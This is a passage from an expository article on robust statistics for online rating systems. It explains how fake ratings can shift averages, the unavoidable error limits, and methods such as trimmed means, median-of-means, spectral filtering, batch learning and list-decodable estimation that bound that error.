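For ε = 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, this unavoidable shift is 0.22 stars. The plain mean can shift by at most ε times the width of the scale, or 0.4 stars, and it shifts that far only when every honest rater gives the same extreme rating. So the best possible rule reduces the mean's worst-case shift by a factor of 2(1−ε), which is less than two.

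If at most m ratings are false additions, the honest mean can't be higher than the average left after dropping the m lowest ratings, or lower than the average left after dropping the m highest. Using the midpoint of these two averages as the score keeps the error within the limit above. For ε below one half, this midpoint equals a weighted mean in which the m highest and m lowest ratings get half weight. For example, with 90 honest ratings of 5 and ten false ratings of 1, the plain mean is 4.6, an error of 0.4, while the midpoint is 4.78, an error of 0.22.

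If the adversary can replace ratings, even this small improvement disappears. Suppose the honest ratings are either 40 fives and 60 ones, with a mean of 2.6, or 60 fives and 40 ones, with a mean of 3.4. By changing ten ratings, the adversary can turn either set into 50 fives and 50 ones. Any rule then gives the same score in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.4 stars in one of them. The plain mean is never off by more than that. So no aggregate has a better worst case than the plain mean when the operator knows nothing about the honest raters except the ends of the scale.

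Robust rules can therefore offer a much better guarantee only when the operator has reason to believe that honest ratings are concentrated. The false ratings at the restaurant were impossible to identify because a large group of honest raters might have given ones or fives.

### When honest raters are known to agree

Let σ be the standard deviation of honest ratings. Suppose the operator knows only σ or an upper limit on it.

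To hide a large error, the adversary needs two populations that differ only in a small share D of raters, with those raters as far from the rest as possible. The variance limits how far. If a share D of raters sit at a distance a from all the others, the variance is D(1−D)a². This can't exceed σ², so a is at most σ/√(D(1−D)), and these raters can move the mean by at most

D × a = σ√(D/(1−D)).

One population can have its distant group above the rest and the other can have it below, which makes the gap between the means twice this amount. Half the gap, with D = ε/(1−ε), is then

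σ√(ε/(1−2ε)).

For small ε, this error is about σ√ε. It grows with the square root of the dishonest share, so to halve it, an operator has to cut that share to roughly a quarter of its original size.

Suppose a hotel has 60 fours, 20 threes and 20 fives, and 20 of these ratings are false. If the fives are false, the honest mean is 3.75, and if the threes are false, it is 4.25. The honest variance is 0.19 in either case, close to the 0.2 of the hotel whose guests mostly agree. Any rule gives the same score in both cases, so it is wrong by at least a quarter of a star in one of them, even though the honest ratings in each case are within a star of each other.

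No pair of populations with this σ has a larger gap. Zhu and colleagues explain this with a mid-point property. Two populations at distance D have a common part, which is what remains of either one after deleting a share D of its raters. If deleting that many raters can move an honest mean by at most ρ, both means are within ρ of the common part's mean, and so within 2ρ of each other. For populations with standard deviation σ, the variance calculation above gives ρ = σ√(D/(1−D)). Zhu and colleagues call a population resilient if deleting a small share of it barely moves its mean, and they show that resilience is enough for robust estimation.

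An attack can shift the mean without leaving any outliers. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes an adversary who lowers all honest ratings above a high cut-off to the cut-off. The result looks like an honest sample from a population without an upper tail, so there are no suspicious ratings to remove. In the paper's example, nearly everyone gives 0, and a share ε of raters is split evenly between σ/√ε and −σ/√ε. If the adversary changes the upper group's ratings to 0, the mean falls by σ√ε/2.

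Stronger assumptions about honest ratings lower the limit. Diakonikolas and Kane give the standard rates, which leave out constant factors:

| What the operator knows about honest ratings | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| Their variance is at most σ² | σ√ε |
| Extreme ratings are as rare as in a bell curve (*sub-Gaussian*) | σε√log(1/ε) |
| They follow a bell curve (*Gaussian*) | σε |

The sub-Gaussian rate is lower because far fewer honest raters can be far from the mean. A variance limit alone allows 1% of raters to sit almost 10σ above the mean, which moves the mean by about 0.1σ. In a bell curve, the highest 1% begin at 2.3σ above the mean and contribute about 0.027σ to it. In general, the highest share ε of a sub-Gaussian population lies about σ√log(1/ε) above the mean, and multiplying this distance by ε gives the rate.

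The general argument shows that the error for sub-Gaussian ratings cannot fall to σε even if the adversary can only add ratings, although Lugosi and Mendelson suggest it might. If the fraction D of raters with the highest ratings in a bell curve moves to the middle, the new distribution is still sub-Gaussian and is D away from the original, but its mean is lower by Dσ√log(1/D), up to a constant factor.

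When honest ratings follow a bell curve, the operator knows the curve's shape and only has to find its centre. A bell curve has no distant group of raters for the adversary to fake, so the adversary can only make the operator confuse two slightly displaced curves. Half the largest displacement that can be hidden this way is exactly the amount by which added ratings can shift the median, so no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

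The same rate holds whenever honest data are symmetric around their mean, even if they don't follow a bell curve. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (Peng, Prasadan and Neykov, 2026) proves that the squared error is then of order ε²σ², compared with εσ² when only the variance is limited. The results also hold for multivariate data. Symmetry is hard to justify for star ratings, however, because a hotel with an honest mean of 4.5 can get ratings at most half a star above the mean but up to three and a half stars below it.

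The exact limits for an adversary who adds ratings are as follows.

| Dishonest share | Scale from 1 to 5, no other assumption | Standard deviation at most σ | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 stars | 0.10σ | 0.013σ |
| 5% | 0.11 stars | 0.24σ | 0.066σ |
| 10% | 0.22 stars | 0.35σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.50 stars | 0.58σ | 0.32σ |
| 40% | 1.33 stars | 1.41σ | 0.97σ |

On a five-star scale with 10% false ratings, knowing σ lowers the limit only if σ is below 0.63 stars. With 1% false ratings, σ must be below 0.2 stars. A small group of honest raters at the far end of the scale adds little to the variance, so a variance limit rarely rules out such a group. Knowing that no such group exists helps the operator more than knowing σ.

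### Why more ratings do not remove the error

If the restaurant had 10,000 ratings instead of 100, split evenly between fives and ones, and 1,000 of the ratings were false, the possible honest means would still be 2.78 and 3.22. More ratings give a more precise estimate of the combined distribution of honest and false ratings, but no way to separate the two.

For honest ratings with a limited variance, de Juan and Mazuelas combine this error with the one due to chance in who happened to rate. Let N be the total number of ratings and p the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Then the best possible error is proportional to

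σ(√(log(2/p)/N) + √ε).

Only the first term shrinks as ratings accumulate. The two terms are equal at N = log(2/p)/ε, and the error flattens out beyond that point. For p = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, this is 37 ratings if 10% are false and about 370 if 1% are false. Either way, about four of the item's ratings are false at that point, since εN = log(2/p) ≈ 3.7. With more ratings than this, an operator reduces the error mainly by lowering the share of false ratings.

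For bell-curve ratings the floor is lower, so it takes more ratings to reach. Setting ε equal to the first term gives N = log(2/p)/ε², or about 370 ratings when 10% are false and 37,000 when 1% are. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* uses this comparison to find how many outliers the best method can tolerate before they add more error than chance does. For a bell curve the number grows like √N, so an item with 10,000 ratings could tolerate roughly 100 false ones. If only the variance is limited, the number stays at a handful however many ratings there are.

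### Rules that reach the limits

The trimmed mean reaches the rate σ√ε. By the variance limit, a share ε of honest ratings can't all lie much further than σ/√ε from the mean. If the trimmed mean drops slightly more than ε at each end, any false rating that remains is within about that distance. The remaining false ratings can move the score by at most about ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε, and dropping honest ratings from the ends can move it by a similar amount.

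Lugosi and Mendelson prove this for a variant that moves extreme ratings to a cut-off instead of dropping them. It uses half of the ratings to set the two cut-offs and averages the other half. The variant also achieves the lower sub-Gaussian rate when the honest ratings allow it, and nobody has to specify which case applies. It needs only an upper limit on ε, though the error bound then depends on that limit.

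Oliveira and colleagues show that the ordinary trimmed mean is also optimal up to a constant factor against an adversary who replaces ratings. Their version drops εN + log(4/p) ratings at each end, where the log term allows for chance. With 1,000 ratings, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, that is 105 ratings per end. Their theorem covers honest ratings with infinite variance, which could arise on an unbounded scale like ERC-8004's.

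They knew of no other rule for a single mean with all these properties. Catão, Resende and Orenstein (2025), in *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage*, have since proved similar guarantees for a wide family of rules. These rules start from a rough estimate, such as the median of a separate set of ratings, and correct it with a weighted average of the remaining ratings' deviations from it, giving larger deviations less weight. The rough estimate can be well off the mean without making the final estimate much worse.

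*Median-of-means* divides the ratings at random into equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. A false rating can affect only its own block's average. With 10,000 ratings, 1,000 of them false, at least 1,500 of 2,500 four-rating blocks contain no false ratings, so the median stays within the range of the honest block averages. Averaging four ratings halves their spread. In general, if a fraction ε of the ratings is false, each block can contain about 1/(2.5ε) ratings, which makes the spread of honest block averages proportional to σ√ε.

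de Juan and Mazuelas prove that this is the optimal rate when only the variance is limited, and that the method remains optimal for certain infinite-variance populations. Their theorem requires many blocks, though. At a 95% confidence level and with the 2.5εN blocks used above, it applies only to items with at least 369 ratings.

Median-of-means does worse than the trimmed mean when extreme honest ratings are rare but the ratings are lopsided. Block means of lopsided ratings are still somewhat lopsided, so their median differs from the true mean. Larger blocks reduce this bias but are more likely to contain a dishonest rating. The best compromise gives an error of order σε^(2/3), and de Juan and Mazuelas prove that no number of blocks improves on this order for *sub-exponential* ratings, whose extremes are rare but less so than in a bell curve. For the same ratings, the trimmed mean achieves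 an error of order σε log(1/ε). De Juan and Mazuelas also observed the 2/3 power in experiments with sub-Gaussian ratings.

The operator also has to choose the number of blocks to suit what they assume about honest ratings. With the number that is optimal under a variance limit, the adversary can cause an error of order σ√ε even if honest ratings follow a bell curve. With a number of blocks proportional to N, such as one rating per block, which gives the ordinary median, the error is at most of order σε for a class of symmetric populations. This class includes the bell curve and some populations in which extreme values are much more common. The trimmed mean's error for bell curves is slightly larger, of order σε√log(1/ε).

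These theorems show how the error grows with ε, but their constants are too large for most rating sites. The simpler bound of Lugosi and Mendelson is 10σ√s, where s is the share cut at each end and is at least 8ε. With 1% false ratings, the bound is at least 2.8σ, while the unavoidable error is 0.1σ. For the hotel whose guests agree, 2.8σ is about 1.3 stars, but the plain mean can shift by at most 0.04 stars because the scale is bounded. An operator with a bounded scale gets a tighter bound by calculating the worst-case shift directly from the ratings.

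### Dishonest shares the theorems cover

The median and a heavily trimmed mean have breakdown points near one half, but the guarantees often cover only dishonest shares well below that. De Juan and Mazuelas list the largest share of dishonest raters covered when the variance is limited as 0.13 for Lugosi and Mendelson's trimmed mean, 0.36 for Catoni's M-estimator and 0.4 for median-of-means. In Catoni's estimator, a rating's pull grows only very slowly with its distance from the estimate.

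The trimmed mean's figure of 0.13 comes from slack in the proof. Each cut-off is at least a fraction 8ε of the list from its end, so that it falls among honest ratings even if the adversary concentrates the false ones in the half used to set the cut-offs. The figure is about 1/8, the share ε at which 8ε equals the whole list. In Lugosi and Mendelson's version of the rule, the two cut-offs already cross at 1/16, so the usable range is even smaller. The theorem of Oliveira and colleagues covers any share below one half if there are enough ratings, with a constant that depends on how close the share is to one half.

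Median-of-means requires honest blocks to outnumber spoiled ones, so it uses γεN blocks with γ greater than 2. There can't be more blocks than ratings, so ε can be at most 1/γ, or 0.4 for γ = 2.5. Lowering γ to 2.1 raises this limit to 0.48 but makes the factor in the error bound that depends on γ almost nine times as large.

Better proofs could cover larger shares of false ratings, but the guarantees would still be weak near one half. The unavoidable error σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) is 1.4σ at ε = 0.4, 2.1σ at 0.45 and 4.9σ at 0.49. With 49% false ratings, honest raters are still the majority, but a limit on the variance of their ratings barely narrows down where their mean lies.

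## What is gained by judging each rater across many items?

The limits on a single score apply when an operator looks at one item at a time, but most rating sites have more data than that. If a dishonest rater has scored a hundred hotels, the operator can examine all hundred ratings together. A *rater vector* is the list of all the ratings one rater gives, with one entry per item, and d is the number of items.

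An attack on d items causes d shifts, usually summarized by the *total error*, the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of 100 items shifts by 0.1, the total error is 0.1 × √100 = 1. Dividing the total error by √d gives the shift of a typical item.

### Small lies on many items

Suppose honest ratings of each of 100 items are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and are independent across items. One rater in ten is dishonest and rates every item exactly 1 above its honest mean. There are enough raters that sampling error is negligible. No single false rating looks unusual, since 16% of honest raters rate any given item even higher.

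Each item's median moves to the 55.6% quantile of the honest ratings, 0.14 above the honest mean. The total error is 1.4 over 100 items and would be 14 over 10,000. In general, the total error of item-by-item medians grows like ε√d. A different rule for single items would hardly help, because no rule has a worst-case shift below 0.14 for one bell-curve item with this share of false ratings. The plain means shift by 0.1 each, for a total error of 1.0 over 100 items, which also grows with √d.

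The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the rater vectors. Every rater pulls on it with equal force. The honest raters' pulls mostly cancel, but the dishonest raters all pull in the same direction, so the total error in the example is about 1.1. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows that this error also grows with the number of items.

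Checking raters one by one doesn't expose the attack either. An honest vector lies about √100 = 10 away from the vector of honest means, because its 100 squared deviations average 1. A dishonest vector that is off by 1 on every item is also exactly 10 away. The dishonest vectors in the example would be easy to spot because they are identical, but the raters can easily avoid this by adding 0.8 to each item plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their vectors then all differ and still lie about 10 from the honest means. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) note in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the mean can be off by an amount of order ε√d even after the operator has removed every obvious outlier.

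The *Tukey median*, a rule statisticians have long had, avoids the factor √d. It is a vector that is close to the middle of the ratings in every weighted combination of the items. For bell-curve ratings, its total error is of order ε, however many items there are. However, computing it is NP-hard, and a variant that Diakonikolas and Kane describe requires checking a number of combinations that grows exponentially with d. If that number were 2ᵈ, 100 items would require about 10³⁰ checks. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues and Lai and colleagues independently published fast methods that remove all or nearly all of the error's dependence on d.

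### Why a coordinated attack shows up in the variance

Both methods look for unusual variance in weighted combinations of items. A *direction* is a set of weights, one per item, whose squares add up to 1. Each rater's score in that direction is the weighted sum of their ratings. With equal weights of 1/10 for the 100 items, honest scores have a variance of 1. A dishonest rater who adds 1 to every item scores 100 × 1/10 = 10 points above the honest average, which is ten standard deviations. The small lies on each item add up, while an honest rater's deviations largely cancel.

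Let D be the distance between the average dishonest score and the average honest score in some direction. The dishonest raters then shift the overall mean in that direction by δ = εD. The variance of all the scores is

(1−ε) × honest variance + ε × dishonest variance + ε(1−ε)D².

Since D = δ/ε, the last term equals (1−ε)δ²/ε, or about δ²/ε when ε is small. A share ε of raters can't shift the mean by δ without adding this much variance. In the example, δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the added variance is 9 and the variance in the common direction rises from 1 to about 10. The subtler attack, which adds 0.8 plus noise, still raises it to 6.7.

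If a smaller group of dishonest raters causes the same shift, it is easier to detect, because each member's ratings have to be further from the honest ones. Dishonest raters whose errors point in random directions are harder to detect, because they add little variance in any one direction, but their errors mostly cancel in the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore point out that an operator only has to find the dishonest raters whose errors pull the mean in the same direction.

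The operator can also use this argument to test the plain mean without knowing who is lying. If the variance in every direction is at most λ above the honest value, the mean's total error is at most of order √(ελ), plus a term that accounts for the dishonest raters' ability to remove honest ratings.

### Filtering step by step

*Spectral filtering* repeats this test and removes raters until the data pass it. The version below combines the steps in Diakonikolas and Kane with the short procedure in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017).

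1. Discard every rater whose vector is much further from the item-by-item medians than an honest vector would be.
2. Compute the mean vector and the *covariance matrix*, a d × d table that gives, for each pair of items, the average product of the raters' deviations from the two means.
3. Find the direction in which the raters' scores vary most. This is the table's top eigenvector, which standard software can compute quickly.
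4. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest raters would produce, publish the mean of the remaining vectors.
5. Otherwise, remove the raters who are far out in that direction, or give them less weight, and return to step 2.

In the 100-item example, step 3 finds the direction that weights every item equally. The average score is 1 point above the honest average, so honest scores centre 1 point below it and dishonest scores lie 9 points above it. Dropping everyone more than 5 points from the average removes all the dishonest raters and about three in 100,000 honest ones. The variance in every direction is then about 1, and the mean of the remaining vectors is almost exactly the honest mean.

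When honest and dishonest scores overlap, any cut removes some honest raters too. The method still makes progress as long as it removes more dishonest raters than honest ones. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the operator knows how many should lie beyond each cut-off. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when there is excess variance, some cut-off has so many more raters beyond it than expected that at least two thirds of all the raters beyond it are dishonest.

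Without a known curve, the operator can randomly remove raters from the share ε with the most extreme scores, giving each a chance of removal proportional to their squared distance from the average score. On average, this removes at least as many dishonest raters as honest ones, so the number of honest raters removed is unlikely to far exceed the original number of dishonest raters. The operator can instead reduce each rater's weight in proportion to their squared distance along the top direction, as in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). Diakonikolas and Kane report that random removal usually needs only a few rounds on real data, whereas reweighting may take as many rounds as there are dishonest raters.

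An adversary can hide a shift in the mean by creating more variance in another direction. Lai and colleagues describe an adversary who places a few false points at both ends of one direction, creating a large variance there without moving the mean, and uses the remaining false points to shift the mean in a perpendicular direction. Filtering handles this by running in rounds, so that after the first group of points is removed, a later round can find the group that shifts the mean.

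Lai and colleagues instead remove outliers and then split the directions into a half with less variance and a half with more. They use the plain mean in the low-variance half. An attack that shifted the mean there would also have to raise the variance of every direction in the other half, and removing distant outliers leaves too little total variance for that. They repeat the procedure on the high-variance half until a single direction remains, where they take the median. With 100 items, this takes about seven rounds. The error includes a factor of √log d, which filtering avoids. Their program handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

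### How much error remains

An adversary who knows about the filter will tell smaller lies. The filter stops when no direction has a variance above 2. The table compares four attacks by 10% of raters on the 100 items. In the last, the dishonest raters lie about one item and score the other 99 honestly.

| Amount added by dishonest raters | Largest variance | Total error of plain means | Total error of item medians | Total error after filtering |
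|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every item | 9.9 | 1.00 | 1.40 | about 0 |
| 0.3 on every item | 1.7 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 on every item | 1.1 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 on one item | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

False ratings that are off by 0.15 shift the medians as much as ones that are off by 1, because a median depends only on where a false rating falls in the sorted list. The filter doesn't detect the smaller lies, but they barely move the mean. An attack that only adds ratings must keep the total error below about 0.35 to avoid raising the variance above 2, so a typical item's score moves by at most 0.035.

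The last row shows the method's main limit. The guarantee covers the total error, so an adversary can concentrate all of it on one item. That item's filtered mean is then 0.30 too high, while its median would be only 0.14 too high. Judging raters across many items protects a catalogue against broad manipulation, but it gives an owner who cares about a single hotel no better guarantee than the one-item bound.

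Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 wouldn't eliminate the error, because an adversary who can replace ratings can also lower the honest variance. If they remove the 10% of honest raters with the most extreme scores in some direction, the honest variance in that direction falls from 1 to 0.62. Their own raters can then shift the mean by 0.22 without raising the total variance above 1. For small ε, removing the extremes of a bell curve lowers its variance by order ε log(1/ε). Setting δ²/ε equal to this gives a total error of order ε√log(1/ε).

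When the operator knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the total error is of order σ√ε. Both rates are the same as for a single item, but here they cover all d items together. No method can guarantee a total error below the single-item limit, because the adversary can always attack just one item.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also cover up-or-down votes, assuming that each honest rater's votes on the d items are independent. They prove an error bound of order ε√log(1/ε) if no item is close to unanimous, and √(ε log(1/ε)) otherwise.

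### What the filter needs from honest raters

To use the filter, the operator has to know how much honest ratings vary, and real raters often differ in ways that affect many items at once. Suppose each honest rater has a personal level of generosity, with a standard deviation of 0.3, that raises or lowers all their ratings. In the direction that weights all items equally, the honest variance is then 1 + 100 × 0.3² = 10. This is the same variance as under the attack that added 1 to every item, even though all the raters here are honest. If the operator allows for a variance of 10, the rate σ√ε gives √10 × √0.1 = 1, which is no better than the total error of the plain means in the example.

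Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings removes differences in generosity. It also removes information about how good the items are overall, and dishonest raters can respond by raising their ratings of half the items and lowering the rest. Honest raters of films or books may also prefer different genres, which again creates directions in which honest ratings vary widely. So the method works best when honest raters differ mainly by independent noise.

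Judging raters across many items also takes many raters. Even with no attack, chance makes the variance look larger in some directions than in others. For n honest raters and d items, with independent ratings of variance 1, the largest observed variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 100 items, that is 1.8 for 900 raters and 4.2 for 90. Chance also gives the mean a total error of about √(d/n), which is 0.33 for 900 raters and 1.05 for 90. With 90 raters, chance causes as much error as the original attack caused in the plain means.

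Ignoring constants, the theory in Diakonikolas and Kane requires d/ε² raters when extreme ratings from honest raters are as rare as in a bell curve, and roughly d/ε when only the variance is limited. In the example, that means 10,000 raters in the first case and roughly 1,000 in the second. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation with Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* notes that all the near-optimal algorithms have such requirements, and tests what happens when there is less data than they require.

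Stronger assumptions about the dishonest raters can lower the error further. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* assumes that each dishonest rater can shift their ratings by any amount but has the same bell-curve noise as an honest rater. The error can then shrink to zero as the number of raters grows. The paper gives the first fast method for many dimensions that tolerates a constant share of such raters. A rating site can't rely on this assumption, because dishonest raters don't have to imitate honest noise.

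The basic theory assumes that every rater has scored every item, but on most sites nearly all of these scores are missing. The theory also requires an honest majority. For cases where honest raters are a minority, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a method that returns a short list of possible answers instead of one.

### Repeated ratings of the same seller

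A rater can also rate the same thing many times, as when a buyer orders from one seller 25 times and rates each order. If each rater gives the seller k ratings, the operator can average each rater's ratings and take the median of those averages, which is median-of-means with one block per rater. If honest ratings are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the honest raters' averages have a standard deviation of σ/√k. For σ = 1 star, k = 25 and a dishonest fraction of ε = 0.1, dishonest raters can shift the score by about 0.03 stars, compared with 0.14 if each rater gave a single bell-curve rating.

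The improvement depends on keeping track of who gave which rating. If the operator pools all the ratings and takes their mean, dishonest raters can give 25 fives each and shift the score as far as they could with one five each.

Qiao and Valiant (2017) started the theoretical work on this problem in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people mean when they mistype, using data from millions of phones, some of which may belong to saboteurs. Each phone provides a *batch* of k observations, too few to learn from alone. A fraction ε of the batches can contain anything.

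The aim is to learn the whole distribution, which for a seller means the share of ratings at each number of stars. Honest raters may differ somewhat, so let ω be the largest total variation distance between any honest rater's own distribution and the target. Qiao and Valiant prove that the best possible error, also in total variation distance, is of order

ω + ε/√k.

They also prove that no method can reliably achieve an error below ω + ε/√(8k), even with infinitely many raters.

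Judging each rater across many items helps because the adversary has to fake whole batches of ratings. Suppose ratings are up or down and ε = 0.1. With one rating per person, an adversary who adds ratings can make positive shares of 44.4% and 55.6% look identical, as at the restaurant with 50 fives and 50 ones, because their total variation distance is only ε/(1−ε) = 0.11. The unavoidable error is then 5.6 percentage points. Batches of 25 ratings from these populations are much easier to tell apart, with a distance of about 0.42. The adversary can make batches look identical only if their distance is at most 0.11, which means positive shares no further apart than about 48.6% and 51.4%, so the unavoidable error falls to 1.4 points. When two populations are close, the distance between batches of k ratings grows like √k times the distance between single ratings.

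Collecting more ratings from the same people reduces the error that dishonest raters cause, which adding new people doesn't remove. But the part of the error due to ω, the spread in honest raters' personal averages, remains. If honest buyers' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars because the seller treats them differently, their batch averages will vary by at least that much, no matter how often they order.

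Qiao and Valiant's main method uses every subset of the possible ratings, such as "four or five stars". For each subset, it counts how many of each rater's k ratings fall in it, then finds an underlying share that would explain these counts for all but a small fraction of raters. It then finds a distribution that fits all the estimated shares. The number of subsets doubles with each additional possible rating, so the method is far too slow when the possible values are the words in a dictionary, but a five-star scale has only 32 subsets.

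The theorem's constants are less practical. It covers only dishonest shares below 1/900, and its proof bounds the error by 6ω + 120ε/√k. When honest raters share one distribution, pooling all the ratings has an error of at most ε, apart from chance. The proven bound is lower only if each rater gives more than 14,400 ratings. For a single score, the median of rater averages does much better, at least when the averages roughly follow a bell curve.

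### Faster methods and more realistic raters

Later work has mostly made learning whole distributions faster. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) achieves an error of order ω + ε^(1−1/t)√(t/k) for a whole number t that the operator chooses. A larger t improves the dependence on ε, but the running time and the number of raters needed grow steeply. The algorithm in Jain and Orlitsky's *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) needs far fewer raters, about c/ε² up to logarithmic factors according to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), where c is the number of possible ratings.

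In October 2026, *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* gave a polynomial-time method for the case where all honest batches come from one distribution, with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k). Reaching that error with failure probability p takes about (c + log(1/p))/(ε² log(1/ε)) raters. With c = 5 possible ratings, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, this is about 350 raters, ignoring constants. The number doesn't depend on k, so longer batches improve accuracy without requiring more raters.

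When raters score d items k times each, small lies on many items again become a problem. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) prove that several popular methods have a worst-case error of order ε√(d/k) for bell-curve data, although the lower limit on the error is only of order ε/√k. With 100 items, the difference is a factor of ten. These methods include pulling every rater's estimate towards a common centre and giving each rater an outlier score. The paper's filtering-based method reaches the lower limit, up to logarithmic factors, over a broad range of conditions. It also works when honest raters differ, and it estimates a separate answer for each honest rater as well as an overall one.

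An honest rater's batch may contain some false ratings, for example because someone briefly took over the account. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, study a "double corruption" of this kind, in which a share ε of users is entirely adversarial and the remaining users' data come from distributions that deviate from the target by a limited amount. According to Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, an adversary in this model can also alter part of the data in the good batches.

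Ng and colleagues themselves study how the error depends on extreme honest ratings. Their condition is a limit on the v-th *moment*, the average of the v-th power of a rating's distance from the mean. Apart from the effects of chance and privacy, the error is then of the order of the larger of

(ε/k)^(1−1/v) and ε/√k.

If only the variance is limited (v = 2), the error is of order √(ε/k), which is the one-item rate σ√ε divided by √k. If the fourth moment is also limited, the error improves to ε/√k once k exceeds about 1/ε, or ten ratings per rater when ε is 0.1. Averages of many independent ratings are close to a bell curve even if single ratings are not, so with long enough batches an operator gets the bell-curve rate without assuming that single ratings follow one.

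On real sites, some raters give many more ratings than others. For bell-curve data, Ng and colleagues sort raters into groups with similar batch sizes and show that using only the most informative group gives the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose 100,000 buyers have each rated a seller once, another 1,000 have each rated it 100 times, and 10% of each group is dishonest. Both groups supply 100,000 ratings, so chance affects them equally. But dishonest raters can shift the score by an amount of order 0.1σ in the first group and only 0.01σ in the second, so the operator loses little by ignoring the 100,000 occasional buyers.

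This result assumes that frequent raters are as likely to be dishonest as occasional ones. An adversary who knows that the site relies on frequent raters will create accounts that rate often. If all 1,000 frequent buyers are honest, 1,001 false accounts with 100 ratings each outnumber them, even though these accounts are only about 1% of everyone who has rated the seller.

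## What can be learned when honest raters are a minority?

The guarantees so far fail if false accounts outnumber honest raters. They can also fail in crowdsourcing, where strangers do small tasks for pay. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out that most of these workers could be unreliable or malicious. When the honest share α is one half or less, no method can reliably find one accurate answer from the ratings alone, but some methods can narrow the possibilities to a short list.

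### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose honest raters give 50 of a site's 100 hotels an average of four stars and the other 50 an average of two. An equal number of dishonest raters copy the honest ratings but swap the two sets of hotels. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes this attack. Both groups of raters have the same average, the same spread and the same level of agreement, so nothing in the ratings shows which 50 hotels are the good ones.

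The two groups' mean ratings differ by 2 stars at each of the 100 hotels, so the Euclidean distance between them is 2 × √100 = 20. Any single set of estimated ratings must therefore be at least 10 away from one group's means, or about one star at a typical hotel. Giving every hotel three stars achieves this minimum error but doesn't help anyone choose a hotel.

This argument covers every rule, whereas the earlier ceiling of one half on the breakdown point applied only to rules whose score shifts when the ratings shift. On an unbounded scale, the adversary can shift the copy any distance, so the error has no limit, as Charikar and colleagues note. If α is below one half, the adversary can make the same copy and have dishonest raters left over.

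### Returning a list

*List-decodable estimation* returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be within some distance η of the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder can return several possible originals for a badly garbled message.

Balcan, Blum and Vempala, in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (2008), introduced the idea of returning a few possible groupings of a set of objects and letting a user or an expert choose. In one of their examples, the documents cover baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI. Even an algorithm that knows there should be three groups can't tell whether to merge the two sports or the two computing subjects. Their bounds held only when a small share of the data was adversarial, and the list of groupings could become extremely long in high dimensions. Charikar and colleagues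 extended the idea to estimation with a dishonest majority.

They expect a short list to work because false ratings close to the honest ones can't bias the answer much, and false ratings far from them form a separate group. For example, suppose 9,000 raters in three equal camps have all rated 300 hotels. The table gives each camp's average rating for the 100 city, 100 beach and 100 mountain hotels.

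| Raters | City | Beach | Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camp | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Second camp | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third camp | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| All raters together | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Any one of the camps could be the honest one, so α is 1/3. The mean of all the ratings is three stars for every hotel, which isn't the view of any camp. The operator could publish the three camps' averages instead, but has to be sure that hundreds of other answers don't fit the data equally well.

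### Why the list is short

In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) use a count of raters to prove that the list can be short. Let N be the number of raters, and let u be a distance large enough that, in any direction (again, a weighted combination of the items), at most a share α/20 of the honest population lies further than u from the population's mean. Among the actual honest raters, this share can be larger by chance, but it stays below α/10 if there are enough raters.

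1. Call an answer credible if it has its own group of αN raters, of whom at most a share α/10 are u or more away from it in any direction. The honest raters are such a group, so the honest mean is credible.
2. Take two credible answers that are at least 2u apart, and compare raters along the line between them. Nobody can be less than u from both answers, so anyone who belongs to both groups is an exception in at least one of them. In the example, a group has 3,000 raters and may have 100 exceptions, so two groups share at most 200 raters.
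3. Suppose there were four credible answers, all at least 2u apart. Their groups would have 12,000 places. The six pairs of groups share at most 1,200 raters between them, so the four groups would contain at least 10,800 different people. There are only 9,000 raters, so this is impossible.
4. The operator can therefore list credible answers one at a time, each at least 2u from all the earlier ones, and will have at most three when no more can be added. The honest mean is credible, so it must be within 2u of an answer on the list. Otherwise the operator could still add it.

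The same count allows at most five answers when α = 0.2. For general α, the paper's list has fewer than 5/α answers. No method can guarantee a list much shorter than 1/α, because there can be 1/α camps as different as the three above.

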